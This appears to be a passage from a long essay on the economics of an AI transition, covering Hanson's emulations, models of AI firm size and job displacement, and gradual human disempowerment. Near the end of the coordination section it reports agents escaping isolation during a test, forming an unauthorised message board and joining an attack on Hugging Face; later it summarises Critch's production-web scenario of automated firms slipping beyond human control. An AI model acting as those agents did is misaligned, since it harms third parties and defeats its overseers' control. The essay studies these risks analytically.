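Hanson's forecast requires ems that cost less than people, but on current hardware they would cost far more. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each em would need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI processors. At the middle of that range, an em would cost about $40,000 an hour and do one to five hours of human thinking in that time, making it 40 to 200 times as expensive as a senior professional at $200 an hour. These estimates are rough and were made with the help of an AI model. If the cost halved every two years, ems would match the professional's price after about 11 to 15 years, so cost alone would delay Hanson's scenario but not rule it out.

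Speed is a harder limit. The computers must update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the processors must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds for each step. At ten times, they have 10 microseconds, which is less than the calculation alone takes. At a hundred times, they have one microsecond, which is about how long it takes to send a single message between processors. An em running a thousand times faster than a person would need a very different kind of computer.

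Without that speed, parts of the forecast no longer follow. At five times human speed, a signal from the other side of the Earth would seem to take a third of a second, so ems would have much less reason to crowd together. Weighting votes by speed would also matter less. The effects of copying don't depend on speed, so copies of a few hundred people could still make up most of the workforce, and wages could still fall to the cost of running an em.

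### Caplan's criticisms

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, accepts the technology for the sake of argument but disputes what would follow. He thinks employers would copy the most robot-like people, "humble workaholics" who serve without complaint, and treat the copies as slaves. Hanson reports in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that Caplan told him at least 90 percent of the book's details are wrong in that case. Caplan's answer matters for persistence because enslaved ems would be a firm's equipment rather than its staff, and would not be employees, colleagues or voters.

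In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that people have always varied in how hard they work and how readily they submit. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and economists still use the same theories to understand them. He also argues that threats of pain help only with the most routine physical work, and that nobody would torture today's few hundred most productive people to get more out of them.

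Caplan thinks the main selfish reason for not treating workers as slaves is that employers don't know what each worker can do. With ems, he argues on Bet On It, an employer could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and then hold every other copy to the result. In Overcoming Bias' *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson points to research suggesting that owners treated slaves in complex jobs less harshly because milder treatment gave the slaves better incentives. Caplan's test would work best for tasks that many copies repeat, and less well for inventing or negotiating something new, where an employer has no earlier result for comparison.

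Caplan also rejects monthly doubling. Zoning rules, scarce resources or a single crucial task that ems did badly could each hold growth back, and he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Doubling it would mean that output doubled every seven or eight years, which would give institutions far longer to adapt. Hanson replies that people could have made the same argument before farming and before industry, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. The earlier jumps are a good reason not to dismiss another one, but they are weak evidence that it would be as large as Hanson expects. (The two also disagree about whether ems would leave retired humans their property.)

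### Whether ems would come first

The two-stage path is possible only if ems arrive before other machines can do most jobs. In 2016, Hanson expected ems within roughly a century and thought ordinary machines would need two to four centuries to reach that point. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book, lists as one of the book's most uncertain assumptions that human-level intelligence is too hard to understand for anyone to build it before ems arrive. Developments since then have gone against the order Hanson expected. Language models already do many kinds of office work, while researchers have not yet emulated a complete fly.

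The forum post's author expects AI that matches people within twenty years, and probably within five to ten. Such AI could speed up work on emulation, but growing neurons for experiments would still take months, and technicians would have to slice and scan the brain. The author thinks this would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year.

Hanson presents his book as an account of what would happen if ems were the first cheap human-level AI. If another kind of AI came first, that would not refute the book, but it would remove the gentler of his two paths. People would face ordinary machines directly, and any ems built later would have to fit into an economy already organized around those machines.

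## When differences between machines and people would force reorganisation

People have arranged firms around human limits. People need training and sleep, live in particular places, and can tell each other only part of what they know. AI systems have these limits to a lesser degree. A firm that puts AI systems into roles designed for people keeps paying for arrangements they don't need, so a rival that designs its work around machines can charge less. On this view, competition would replace many of today's institutions even if machines could fill every role in them.

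Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the limits on how large human firms can grow seem intrinsic to people but not to AI. Their chapter surveys open questions for economists, so it mostly offers possibilities rather than findings.

### What each difference makes cheaper

Copying AI systems makes temporary teams cheaper. Once a developer has trained a system, another copy costs only the computing power to run it, whereas another person takes about two decades to raise. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) notes that firms can create or end AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as soon as demand changes. An insurer that relies on people employs enough claims handlers for an ordinary month, so its customers wait after a storm. With AI copies, it could run thousands of handlers one week and very few the next, so it would have little reason to keep a department of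 fixed size.

Copies of a model make the same mistakes, and Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors may not cancel out across a firm or an economy. They point to the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a stock market fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in fifteen minutes. A second copy is also a poor check on the first, so a firm would have reason to use a different model or a person to check the work.

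Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Zhong (2025) of how to order a chain of workers making yes-or-no decisions. Each worker's score is the chance of correcting an error divided by the chance of introducing one, and workers with higher scores should act later. Suppose a human reviewer corrects 60 percent of errors and introduces new ones in 2 percent of cases, for a score of 30. She should act after a machine that corrects 80 percent and introduces new ones in 8 percent, for a score of 10. If the machine introduced errors in only 1 percent of cases, its score would be 80 and it should act last instead.

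Shared knowledge makes large teams cheaper to run. An employee who learns why customers are leaving has to explain it to colleagues, who will take in only some of it, whereas a firm can copy an improvement in one AI agent to all the others. *AgentFugue* (2026) tested a simpler kind of sharing, in which copies of one agent shared their work on long search tasks through a common hub. As the team grew from one copy to eight, each copy made fewer searches and visited fewer pages because it could use partial work from the others. The quality of each copy's work stopped improving at about five copies. If sharing worked well in larger teams, firms would need fewer managers and meetings to pass information along. Hadfield and Koh add that developers could in principle design agents that don't shirk, which would also reduce the need for supervision.

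Machines' speed gives firms a reason to remove people from a process altogether. Suppose a loan application goes through ten steps and a person takes an hour over each. If machines do nine of the steps in a second each, the application still takes just over an hour. Automating the last step cuts the total to ten seconds, which is about 360 times faster. The bank could still have people set the lending rules beforehand or check a sample of decisions afterwards, but they would no longer handle each application. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may also work better with each other than with people, partly because they can monitor colleagues that act at superhuman speed.

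AI workers aren't tied to a location, which makes it cheaper to concentrate work far from customers. A person has to live within reach of the office or have a suitable place to work at home. An AI worker needs a computer, electricity and a connection, so a firm could serve every market from a few data centres and close its branches. This applies much less to physical work that has to be done on site, such as repairing a roof.

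Developers can also make machines more like the people they replace. OpenAI's Operator, an agent released in January 2025, used a web browser as people do, by typing, clicking and scrolling. A firm could give it a clerk's task without rebuilding the website the clerk used. That makes it easier to start replacing people, but a rival whose systems exchange data directly still has an advantage.

### Whether firms would grow or shrink

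In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that one large firm doesn't do all production because coordination gets harder as a firm grows, so at some point it is cheaper to buy the next task from outside than to organise it inside. Hadfield and Koh give two reasons why AI might let firms grow larger before they reach that point. AI agents produce training data as they work, and a firm that improves them with this data can lower its costs as it grows. AI could also make it cheaper for one firm to maintain many unrelated abilities. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023), falling costs of this kind, together with markets that increasingly value similar abilities, suddenly turn an economy of specialised firms into one of a few large firms operating across many industries.

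But AI can also make it cheaper to use the market. Imas and colleagues mention *The Coasean Singularity?*, in which Shahidi and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if AI agents removed the costs of searching for suppliers and agreeing contracts. A firm that can organise a task internally for 10 or buy it from outside for 12 will keep the task. If AI cuts the internal cost to 2 and the outside cost to 1, the firm will buy it instead. Cheaper coordination could therefore reorganise the economy into giant firms or a large number of tiny ones, depending on which cost ends up lower.

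Another way to guess the outcome is Hanson's comparison with today's largest software systems. He argues that people have decades of experience with software, so past software is the best available guide to future software unless there is a good reason to expect particular changes. In a payment network, for example, many banks run parts of the system, and its boundaries don't match those of any one bank. If a machine economy looked like this, shared standards might shape it more than individual firms do.

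Hanson made the comparison in 2016 and did not work it out in detail. Older programs usually fail when they receive data in a form their programmers did not expect. Today's agents can take general instructions in ordinary language and work around many such mismatches. This is a good reason to expect future software to differ from past software, which weakens his comparison.

### Why new firms may reorganise first

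An existing firm has to convert its contracts, software, premises and staff while still serving customers. Such conversions delayed both AT&T's adoption of automatic switches and the benefits of electricity. A new firm has nothing to convert, so it can rent AI workers on its first day, write its procedures for them and hire people only for the work that AI does badly. Imas and colleagues report early evidence that startups built around AI employ fewer people than other startups of the same age.

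Copying also weakens existing firms' protection from newcomers, which once had to recruit and train a workforce before they could compete at scale. Anyone who can pay for the computing power can rent copied agents instead. Existing firms still have customers, licences and records, and they can set up separate subsidiaries that work in the new way. If agents improve with the data they produce, as Hadfield and Koh suggest, a firm that already handles most of an industry's work could improve its agents fastest. New firms therefore have the clearest advantage where customers can switch easily and the work needs no licence.

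### Competence, coordination and the best size of a firm

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas and colleagues build a model in which competition determines how large firms are and whether they employ people, AI or both. Workers differ in competence and coordination. Competence is how well they do the tasks themselves, and it raises output by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination is how well they stay productive as more of them work together.

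Their example begins with six coders and six writers. Coders have a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and writers have the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so its competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its workers' average skills in the two tasks, which gives more weight to the lower one. A coder working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. Equal numbers of coders and writers have an average skill of 5 in each task, so their competence is 5. An AI with a skill of 4 in both tasks would therefore be more competent than any of these people alone, but less competent than an evenly mixed team. Imas and colleagues call this advantage of teams "mosaic intelligence".

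For a firm with m workers and average coordination c, the formula is

output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The constant φ, which is 1.75 in the example, sets the size of this gain. The third factor accounts for the difficulty of working with more colleagues. If c is below 1, this factor shrinks as the firm grows.

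The best size is the one at which these two effects balance. In logarithms, one more worker adds φ/(1+m)² through the division of work and takes away (1−c)/(1+m) through coordination. Setting these equal gives

best size = φ/(1−c) − 1

The coders and writers all have a coordination of 0.75, so their best firm size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. Two firms of six produce 13.8 per worker, or 165.3 in total. A single firm of twelve would produce 158.9.

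Competence doesn't appear in the formula for the best size. Workers who become twice as skilled produce twice as much, but the best firm still has six of them. Better coordination makes firms larger, as the formula shows for a few values:

| Average coordination | Best firm size | Output per worker for each unit of competence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.85 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 0.96 | 43 | 4.8 |
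| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 5.7 |

As long as coordination stays below 1, raising it increases firm size far more than productivity. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.999 makes the best firm almost 300 times as large but only about doubles what each worker produces.

Better AI can also reduce the number of people who work together. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses a separate model in which people direct AI agents and have to combine the results. In this model, the best team size falls from 100 people without AI to 18 with agents that work ten times as fast. Each person produces more, so adding someone to the team gives colleagues more work to integrate than before.

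### A smooth loss of jobs and a sudden one

Imas and colleagues then show two ways AI could displace the same twelve specialists. In both, running one copy of the AI costs 1, and a person can earn 1 elsewhere and will not work for less.

| | AI gets better at tasks | AI gets better at coordination |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | Coordination, at 0.96 | Skill, at 4 |
| What improves | Skill, from 3 to 3.4 | Coordination, from 0.80 to 1.04 |
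| Specialists at work at the start | 4.58, in a firm that also uses AI | 12 |
| What happens to their jobs | They decline smoothly to zero near a skill of 3.30 | They all disappear near a coordination of 0.85 |

(The model allows fractions of a worker.)

In the first path, a firm serving a small market employs both specialists and AI. A balanced group of specialists raises the firm's average skill but lowers its average coordination. As the AI becomes more skilled, the gain in skill shrinks, so the firm gradually employs fewer specialists. The last of them leave when the AI's skill is near 3.30, because their advantage in skill then no longer outweighs their disadvantage in coordination. The advantage is (5 − 3.3)/3.3, or about 0.52. The disadvantage is (0.96 − 0.75) × ln(1+m), which is also about 0.52 for a firm of eleven, roughly the size this market can support.

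However, the smooth path begins after an earlier loss, when only 4.58 of the twelve specialists still have jobs. An AI with a coordination of 0.96 works best in firms of 43. In a market large enough for such firms, it would match the human team's 13.8 at a skill of only about 2.9. The path therefore describes a gradual decline in a small market after AI has already undercut human-only firms in the large one.

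In the second path, the specialists work in firms without AI. At a coordination of 0.80, AI firms produce about 12.2 per copy, less than the human team's 13.8, so the human team stays competitive. At 0.85, the best AI firm has about eleven copies and produces 13.7 per copy. Just above 0.85, AI firms become cheaper, human firms close and all twelve specialists lose their jobs. The AI is still less skilled than the human team, but has overtaken it by working well in a larger firm.

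All specialists remain employed until the jump, but their wages fall beforehand, which is an early sign of it. The formula implies that specialists earn about 1.13 when AI coordination is 0.80, because they produce 13 percent more than the AI. Their pay then falls towards the outside wage of 1.

Proposition 5 in the paper generalises the contrast for an economy with one type of human worker. Let ā(λ) be the highest output per worker that a firm can achieve when a share λ of its workers is human and it has chosen its best size. An AI-only firm then achieves ā(0) and a human-only firm ā(1). The outside wage is w, and running one copy of the AI costs r. The result depends on whether mixing people and machines pays:

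- **Displacement is gradual if ā is strictly concave**, which means that a mixed firm produces more per worker than a weighted average of the two separate kinds. Firms lower their human share continuously, and nobody has a job once 1 + ā′(0)/ā(0) ≤ w/r. The left-hand side is the number of machines that the first person added to an AI-only firm could replace.
- **Displacement is sudden if ā is strictly convex**, which means that a mixed firm produces less than that weighted average. People and machines work in separate firms. Everyone keeps their job while ā(1)/w > ā(0)/r, and everyone loses it when the inequality reverses.

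The proposition also requires that firms can reach their best size. The second part assumes in addition that some AI-only firms are already operating.

A gradual decline in human employment can become sudden as AI improves. Suppose AI is much better than people at tasks but worse at coordination. Adding some people to an AI firm then improves its coordination, so mixed firms do well and lose their human workers slowly. If AI later becomes better at coordination too, adding people lowers both the firm's competence and its coordination. Mixed firms can then lose their advantage, which leaves the remaining human jobs in human-only firms that may all close at the same time. Imas and colleagues therefore think unemployment could rise slowly at first and then jump. Several years of smooth adjustment would be weak evidence that the rest of the transition will be smooth.

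### Why coordination above 1 concentrates large markets

When coordination passes 1, the drawback of having more colleagues becomes a benefit. Output per worker keeps rising with the size of the firm, so there is no best size. Imas and colleagues call such AI "supercooperative". It needn't be better at tasks than the best people, or even coordinate better than the best human coordinator.

For a very large AI firm with coordination γ above 1, the cost of producing a quantity Q is proportional to Q^(1/γ), so cost grows more slowly than output. At γ = 1.04, the second path's final value, dividing production between two equal firms would raise the total cost by about 2.7 percent, and dividing it among a thousand would raise it by about 30 percent. One firm can therefore undercut any group of smaller ones. Proposition 3 in the paper shows that as the market grows without limit, almost all output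 comes from firms about as large as the market itself. If coordination is below 1, each firm's share instead shrinks towards zero, because the industry grows by adding firms of limited size.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a single AI firm takes over the large market, but human-only and mixed firms share a niche market too small for the AI to exploit its advantage fully. All the specialists still have jobs there, but some human coordinators don't, because AI no longer needs them to coordinate its work.

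Once the giant firm satisfies demand, better coordination lets it produce the same amount with fewer copies, so its workforce shrinks even if output rises. Imas and colleagues also say that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent such extreme concentration.

### How much the results depend on the assumptions

In this model, a transition is "sudden" if it happens in a jump as AI capability increases, however long that increase takes. If AI coordination improved by 0.01 a year, human firms would survive the five years it took to rise from 0.80 to 0.85 and then all close at once. If AI skill rose from 3 to 3.3 in a month, the "gradual" transition would be over in that month. The model doesn't specify how fast capability improves, so it can't settle the dispute over whether the transition will take years or decades.

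The model also has no switching costs. Customers move to the cheapest firm immediately, and workers and machines change places without notice periods, leases or retraining. In a real industry, the jump would become a period of closures whose length depended on those frictions. The model also assumes that firms can rent any number of copies at a constant price, but the price of computing might rise if a whole industry tried to rent them at the same time.

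The jump in the second path depends on a small difference in output. At the tipping point, a firm that was half human and half AI would produce 13.77 per worker by the same formula, compared with 13.78 for an all-human or all-AI firm. The difference is only about 0.04 percent. A slight benefit from mixing that the model omits, such as people catching the errors that AI copies share, could turn the jump into a continuous decline. The decline would probably still be steep, because a small improvement in the AI would shift most of the work.

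The outside wage matters even more. Imas and colleagues set it to 1 for the two paths but to 1/4 for the rest of the example. At 1/4, the AI would have to produce about 55 per copy before the specialists lost their jobs. With a skill of 4, it can't produce more than 23 while its coordination is below 1, so the specialists would keep their jobs, but progress in AI would lower their pay. This happens in another of the paper's scenarios. When AI matches the average person in competence and coordination, specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90, but nobody loses a job. People with savings or public support might refuse low pay that others would have to accept, so the same technology could cause unemployment in one country and low wages in another.

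The model also leaves out law. Hadfield and Koh explain that contracts depend on each party having a legal identity, so that the other can sue it, and that AI agents don't yet have one. They describe two remedies. The law could require a registered person or firm to answer for everything an agent does, although courts rarely hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. Or it could treat agents like corporations, with assets in their own name that a court could seize. Until lawmakers choose, an AI-only firm still needs people or an ordinary company to sign its contracts, so some human roles would remain even if machines did all the other work.

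*Organizing Intelligence* is a preprint whose authors work at Google DeepMind, an AI developer. They say their scenarios are not forecasts and call the formula in the example "a little 'ad hoc'". The general propositions don't depend on that exact formula, but the numbers do. Nobody has measured φ for a real firm, so a coordination of 0.85 has no special meaning outside the example.

### How well AI agents work together now

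Imas and colleagues conclude that AI is still poor at coordination. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's *Swarm Scaling* (2026), which finds that output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. In the model, this exponent measures how well AI coordinates, and giant firms would have an unlimited advantage only if it exceeded 1. At the measured values, doubling the number of agents multiplies output by about 1.4 to 1.6, and a hundred agents produce roughly 9 to 23 times as much as one.

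Larger teams of agents achieve more. In *Agensh* (2026), teams tried to reproduce five complex pieces of software in six hours. On average, a single agent's version passed 19 percent of the tests, and the version by a team of 128 passed 29 percent. On one task, the pass rate rose from 34 percent with one agent to 51 percent with 128 and 55 percent with 1,024. The last step used eight times as many agents to gain about four percentage points. However, pass rates can't exceed 100 percent, so they don't translate directly into Ord's exponent. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes a similar pattern in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, in which teams of one to a hundred agents worked on 24-hour tasks and scores rose with diminishing returns.

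Communication is one likely reason. In the teams that *Avalon-M1* studied, code output grew more slowly than the number of agents, while public messages grew faster. Human firms have the same problem, which a coordination value below 1 represents.

Other experiments find a best team size, as the model predicts for AI of this kind. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) divided a hundred copies of a small model into equal teams. Teams of intermediate size did better than a hundred separate agents or one team of a hundred. The best size also depends on the work. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), adding agents to help with planning improved the results up to sixteen, the largest number tested, while adding agents to write or check code stopped helping after four. A single figure for coordination therefore leaves out differences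 within one project, and some parts of a firm might reorganise long before others.

The exponent probably understates what teams are worth, because it leaves out speed. If the exponent is 0.6, ten agents do four times the work of one, so a job costs two and a half times as much but takes a quarter of the time. A firm racing to release a product might pay that. *AutoScientists* (2026) found that running more agents in parallel on scientific experiments was faster at similar quality, though the best number of agents varied between tasks.

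Firms can also let one agent think for longer instead of adding more agents. According to Imas and colleagues, adding agents brings roughly half the gain of extending a single agent's reasoning. This comparison may not hold for very long tasks. Ord points out that the usual measurements stop before a model reaches the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. Beyond that limit, the model must compress its earlier work, and he guesses that the gains from longer reasoning would then slow somewhat. That would make teams relatively more attractive for the large projects that firms care about most.

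Some of the evidence for weak coordination is already dated. Imas and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks and adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. Those studies used older models than the experiments from late 2026. A more recent indication comes from September 2026, when the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in an interview that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs.

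Agents can also organise around the wrong goal. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated set up an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. They organised on a large scale, but in a way that would have been a liability to any employer. In the model, coordination includes working towards the firm's goal, so communication between agents is not enough to raise it.

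Developers could train agents to work together better. *Avalon-M1* studies training agents with collective rewards, whereas much earlier work changed how agents communicated without training them. Imas and colleagues recommend measuring how output grows with the number of identical agents, and repeating the test for each generation of models. Ordinary benchmarks test one agent at a time, so they could miss a small improvement in coordination that was enough to push an industry past its tipping point.

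## The view that institutions survive but people lose their place in them

People could lose most of their influence over the institutions that remain even if machines took over roles one at a time and no industry changed abruptly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. Each time a machine takes over a role, that need shrinks a little. A country could end up with the same ministries, courts and companies, but they could have little reason to look after its citizens.

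People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also simply by being needed. An employer that depends on its staff has to pay them enough to keep them, whatever its owners think of them. Kulveit and colleagues consider this second influence more important and easier to overlook, because no society has ever been without it. For the same reason, nobody can test the argument directly. The best available evidence comes from partial cases, such as states that rely on oil revenue.

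"Gradual" here means that the process can happen without a sudden jump in AI ability or a planned takeover by machines. It doesn't imply any particular number of years.

### How people could lose influence over the economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and about 60 percent of output goes to labour. Most economic activity therefore consists of people making things for other people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay for it because she has a job too.

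Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to break this circle. A firm that has people check every decision will fall behind one that lets machines decide. Employers also have to pay minimum wages, payroll taxes and the cost of safety rules for human staff, but they pay few equivalent charges for AI. As firms replace workers, money that used to go to wages goes to the owners of machines. People who lose their wages also lose much of their say over what firms produce, since firms make what paying customers want. Strikes also become less effective, because machines can do the strikers' work.

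The result could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are richer than today but control a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might be almost free while food and housing are unaffordable.

Whether the mild outcome leads to the severe one depends a lot on what people own. If data centres push up the price of land, a family that rents its home is worse off, but a family that owns a farm could become rich by selling it.

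### How governments could come to need their citizens less

Governments raise much of their money by taxing people's work, so they gain when citizens are healthy, educated and employed. If machines produced most of the output, most revenue would come from AI and its profits. Governments would then have much less to gain from educating their citizens.

Even dictators also depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd and whose families live among the population. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove much of this restraint on rulers, and could let a government stop protests before they grow.

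The legal system depends on people too, because legislators write the laws, and judges and officials use discretion in applying them. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law means. Elections would continue, but elected politicians would decide less. A government would also lose less by taking away citizens' rights once it no longer relied on their taxes or their willingness to fight.

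A nation like this would keep its territory, laws and public offices, but it might lose influence relative to other nations. Countries that rely on people for defence and administration could fall behind countries that automate, which gives every government a reason to automate quickly. Countries with large AI companies could tax their profits, while those that only bought AI services from abroad would lose income tax and gain little to replace it.

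### Why institutions might not correct each other

Governments might restrain companies, and public opinion might restrain governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also work against people. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Companies that grow rich from AI could likewise spend more to fight rules that limit its use.

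Remedies can also shift the problem from the economy to politics. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them for taxes. The government could threaten to stop their payments, and they would have little to withhold in return. Such payments might still be good policy, but they would make voters' control over the government more important while that control was weakening.

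Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Beliefs that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to die out along with those people. Machines could keep spreading such beliefs without being harmed by them.

### The production web

Competition could take control away from people even if nobody intended it to. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines companies buying software that helps managers make decisions. The software works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and firms that automate less fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with each other, because they close deals faster than companies that wait for people. Together with robotic factories, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within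 a few years, most of its human workers have retired on generous terms.

Later in the story, regulators can't show that the web has harmed consumers because its goods are so cheap, and even company directors can't tell whether it is still serving people. By the time people want to stop the companies, they rely on them too heavily to do so. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

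Critch tells the story three times, with different details but the same ending. In one version, software takes over engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch concludes that fixing one company or AI system might not be enough, because competition would lead others to take the same steps. He wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well.

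His story explains why firms would automate, but it explains less well why their owners would stop benefiting. A firm can pay its owners and still grow almost as fast. If an automated firm earns 20 percent a year on its assets, pays out 1 percent of those earnings and reinvests the rest, it grows by 19.8 percent a year. After thirty years, it is about 5 percent smaller than a rival that paid out nothing.

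Supervision could hurt a company far more than paying dividends does. A board that insisted on approving every deal could delay its company as badly as one human step delays an otherwise automated loan application. Competition therefore gives owners a strong reason to stop checking decisions but only a weak reason to give up their dividends. The story ends badly only if the machines' aims also differ from their owners'. Critch assumes that they do, and that the companies' real objectives are whatever training happened to produce, which nobody can read.

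### States that live on oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, compare governments that would depend on AI for income with rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. A government funded by oil does not need educated or productive citizens to pay its bills, and many such governments neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil states still need people to run their industries, offices and armies. Oil also runs out, which gives these states a long-term reason to develop other kinds of work.

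Rich democracies are still far from that position. In the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in roughly half of tax revenue. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5 percent of revenue in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a shift towards the revenue mix of resource-rich countries. By their figures, resources provide about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway, a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

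Their own figures show that this share is a poor guide to how a government treats its people. Norway and the Congo depend on resources to almost the same degree. Norway has put its oil income into a fund worth over $300,000 per citizen, while an estimated 73.5 percent of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison. Both were very poor in the 1970s, each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades, and they later had similar resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers in such states provide for the public when they fear losing power. On this account, Oman built a welfare state because revolt was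 a credible threat.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a government with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones. Norway's route looks more promising. The country had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that relatively democratic countries did not. Today's democracies would likewise have their institutions in place before large AI revenues arrived.

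However, Norway still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from other sources, and it needs people to staff its schools, offices and army. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can survive a partial loss of dependence on its citizens, but no country has yet experienced a nearly complete loss.

### Which roles the law reserves for people

Law could slow the loss of influence by reserving some roles for people. It already does so in several cases, although machines can do much of the work in those roles.

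| Role | Legal position | What a machine can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Only people and entities with legal personhood can own property, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI this status | Manage assets that belong to a person or a company |
| Company director | Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, requires every director to be a human being; the United Kingdom requires at least one | Prepare every decision that the directors approve |
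| Voter | Democracies give the vote only to people, and in national elections mostly to citizens | Advise voters and politicians |
| Official | Rules vary between countries and offices | Draft decisions for an official to sign |

A rule that requires a human director gives courts someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't ensure that the director understands the company's decisions. If a board approves a thousand AI recommendations a week without time to read them, the directors keep their role but lose the influence that used to come with it. Machines that ran a company could also use its legal rights to influence elections, even without a vote. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that US companies have many of the rights of people, including the right to fund political activity.

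Albania has gone furthest in giving a machine a public office. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence, with the job of overseeing public procurement, according to EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that Diella was to award all public contracts with private companies, and that Rama promised this would make them free of corruption. Ministries would hand over the work step by step. Firstpost noted that the government had not disclosed how much human oversight would remain, and that legal experts were unsure how such a minister would fit into the constitution.

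Diella had started as an assistant on the government's website. The German broadcaster DW reported that after the promotion it still appeared there as an avatar that greeted users with simple answers. Global Finance reported that critics called the appointment political theatre and that opposition politicians warned the government could manipulate the system.

The actress Anila Bisha, whose face and voice Diella uses, then went to court. According to DW, she says that the contract she signed in December 2024 covered a chatbot for one year and that nobody told her about a minister. She is asking for €1 million. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed Bisha's case to proceed.

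By September 2026, the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over suspected bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The people who build a machine and write its instructions may be open to bribes even if the machine is not. Rama was still promoting the project at the United Nations that month, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). There is clear evidence that Albania gave a machine a minister's title, but much less evidence that people gave up any power to it.

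Another Albanian plan is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. The government expects to give 83 AI assistants to individual members of parliament by the end of 2026, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The assistants would record sessions, brief members on what they missed and suggest responses during debates. The members would keep their seats and votes but could come to rely on software for much of what they knew and said.

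### Whether people could keep control as owners and voters

People might not need jobs to keep control if they owned the machines. Hanson expects asset values to grow about as fast as the economy, so owners could in principle keep their share of it. To do that, though, they would have to reinvest nearly everything they earned. Suppose the economy grows by 20 percent a year and assets earn the same return. After twenty years, a family that spends half its returns would be nearly seven times as rich but would hold less than a fifth of its original share of the economy. Many people would gladly accept this relative disempowerment.

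Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is good evidence that owners would lose influence, but weak evidence that they would become poor. A bigger problem is that many people own very little and live on their wages. The argument that ownership would protect people also assumes that courts would keep protecting owners who could no longer check how machines managed their property.

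Voters could help people without assets by taxing AI companies and sharing the proceeds. They could also require human approval for important decisions, or restrict what AI may own. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such measures but expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind its rivals. Voters would therefore have to act while governments still needed them, and the main AI powers would have to accept similar limits. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

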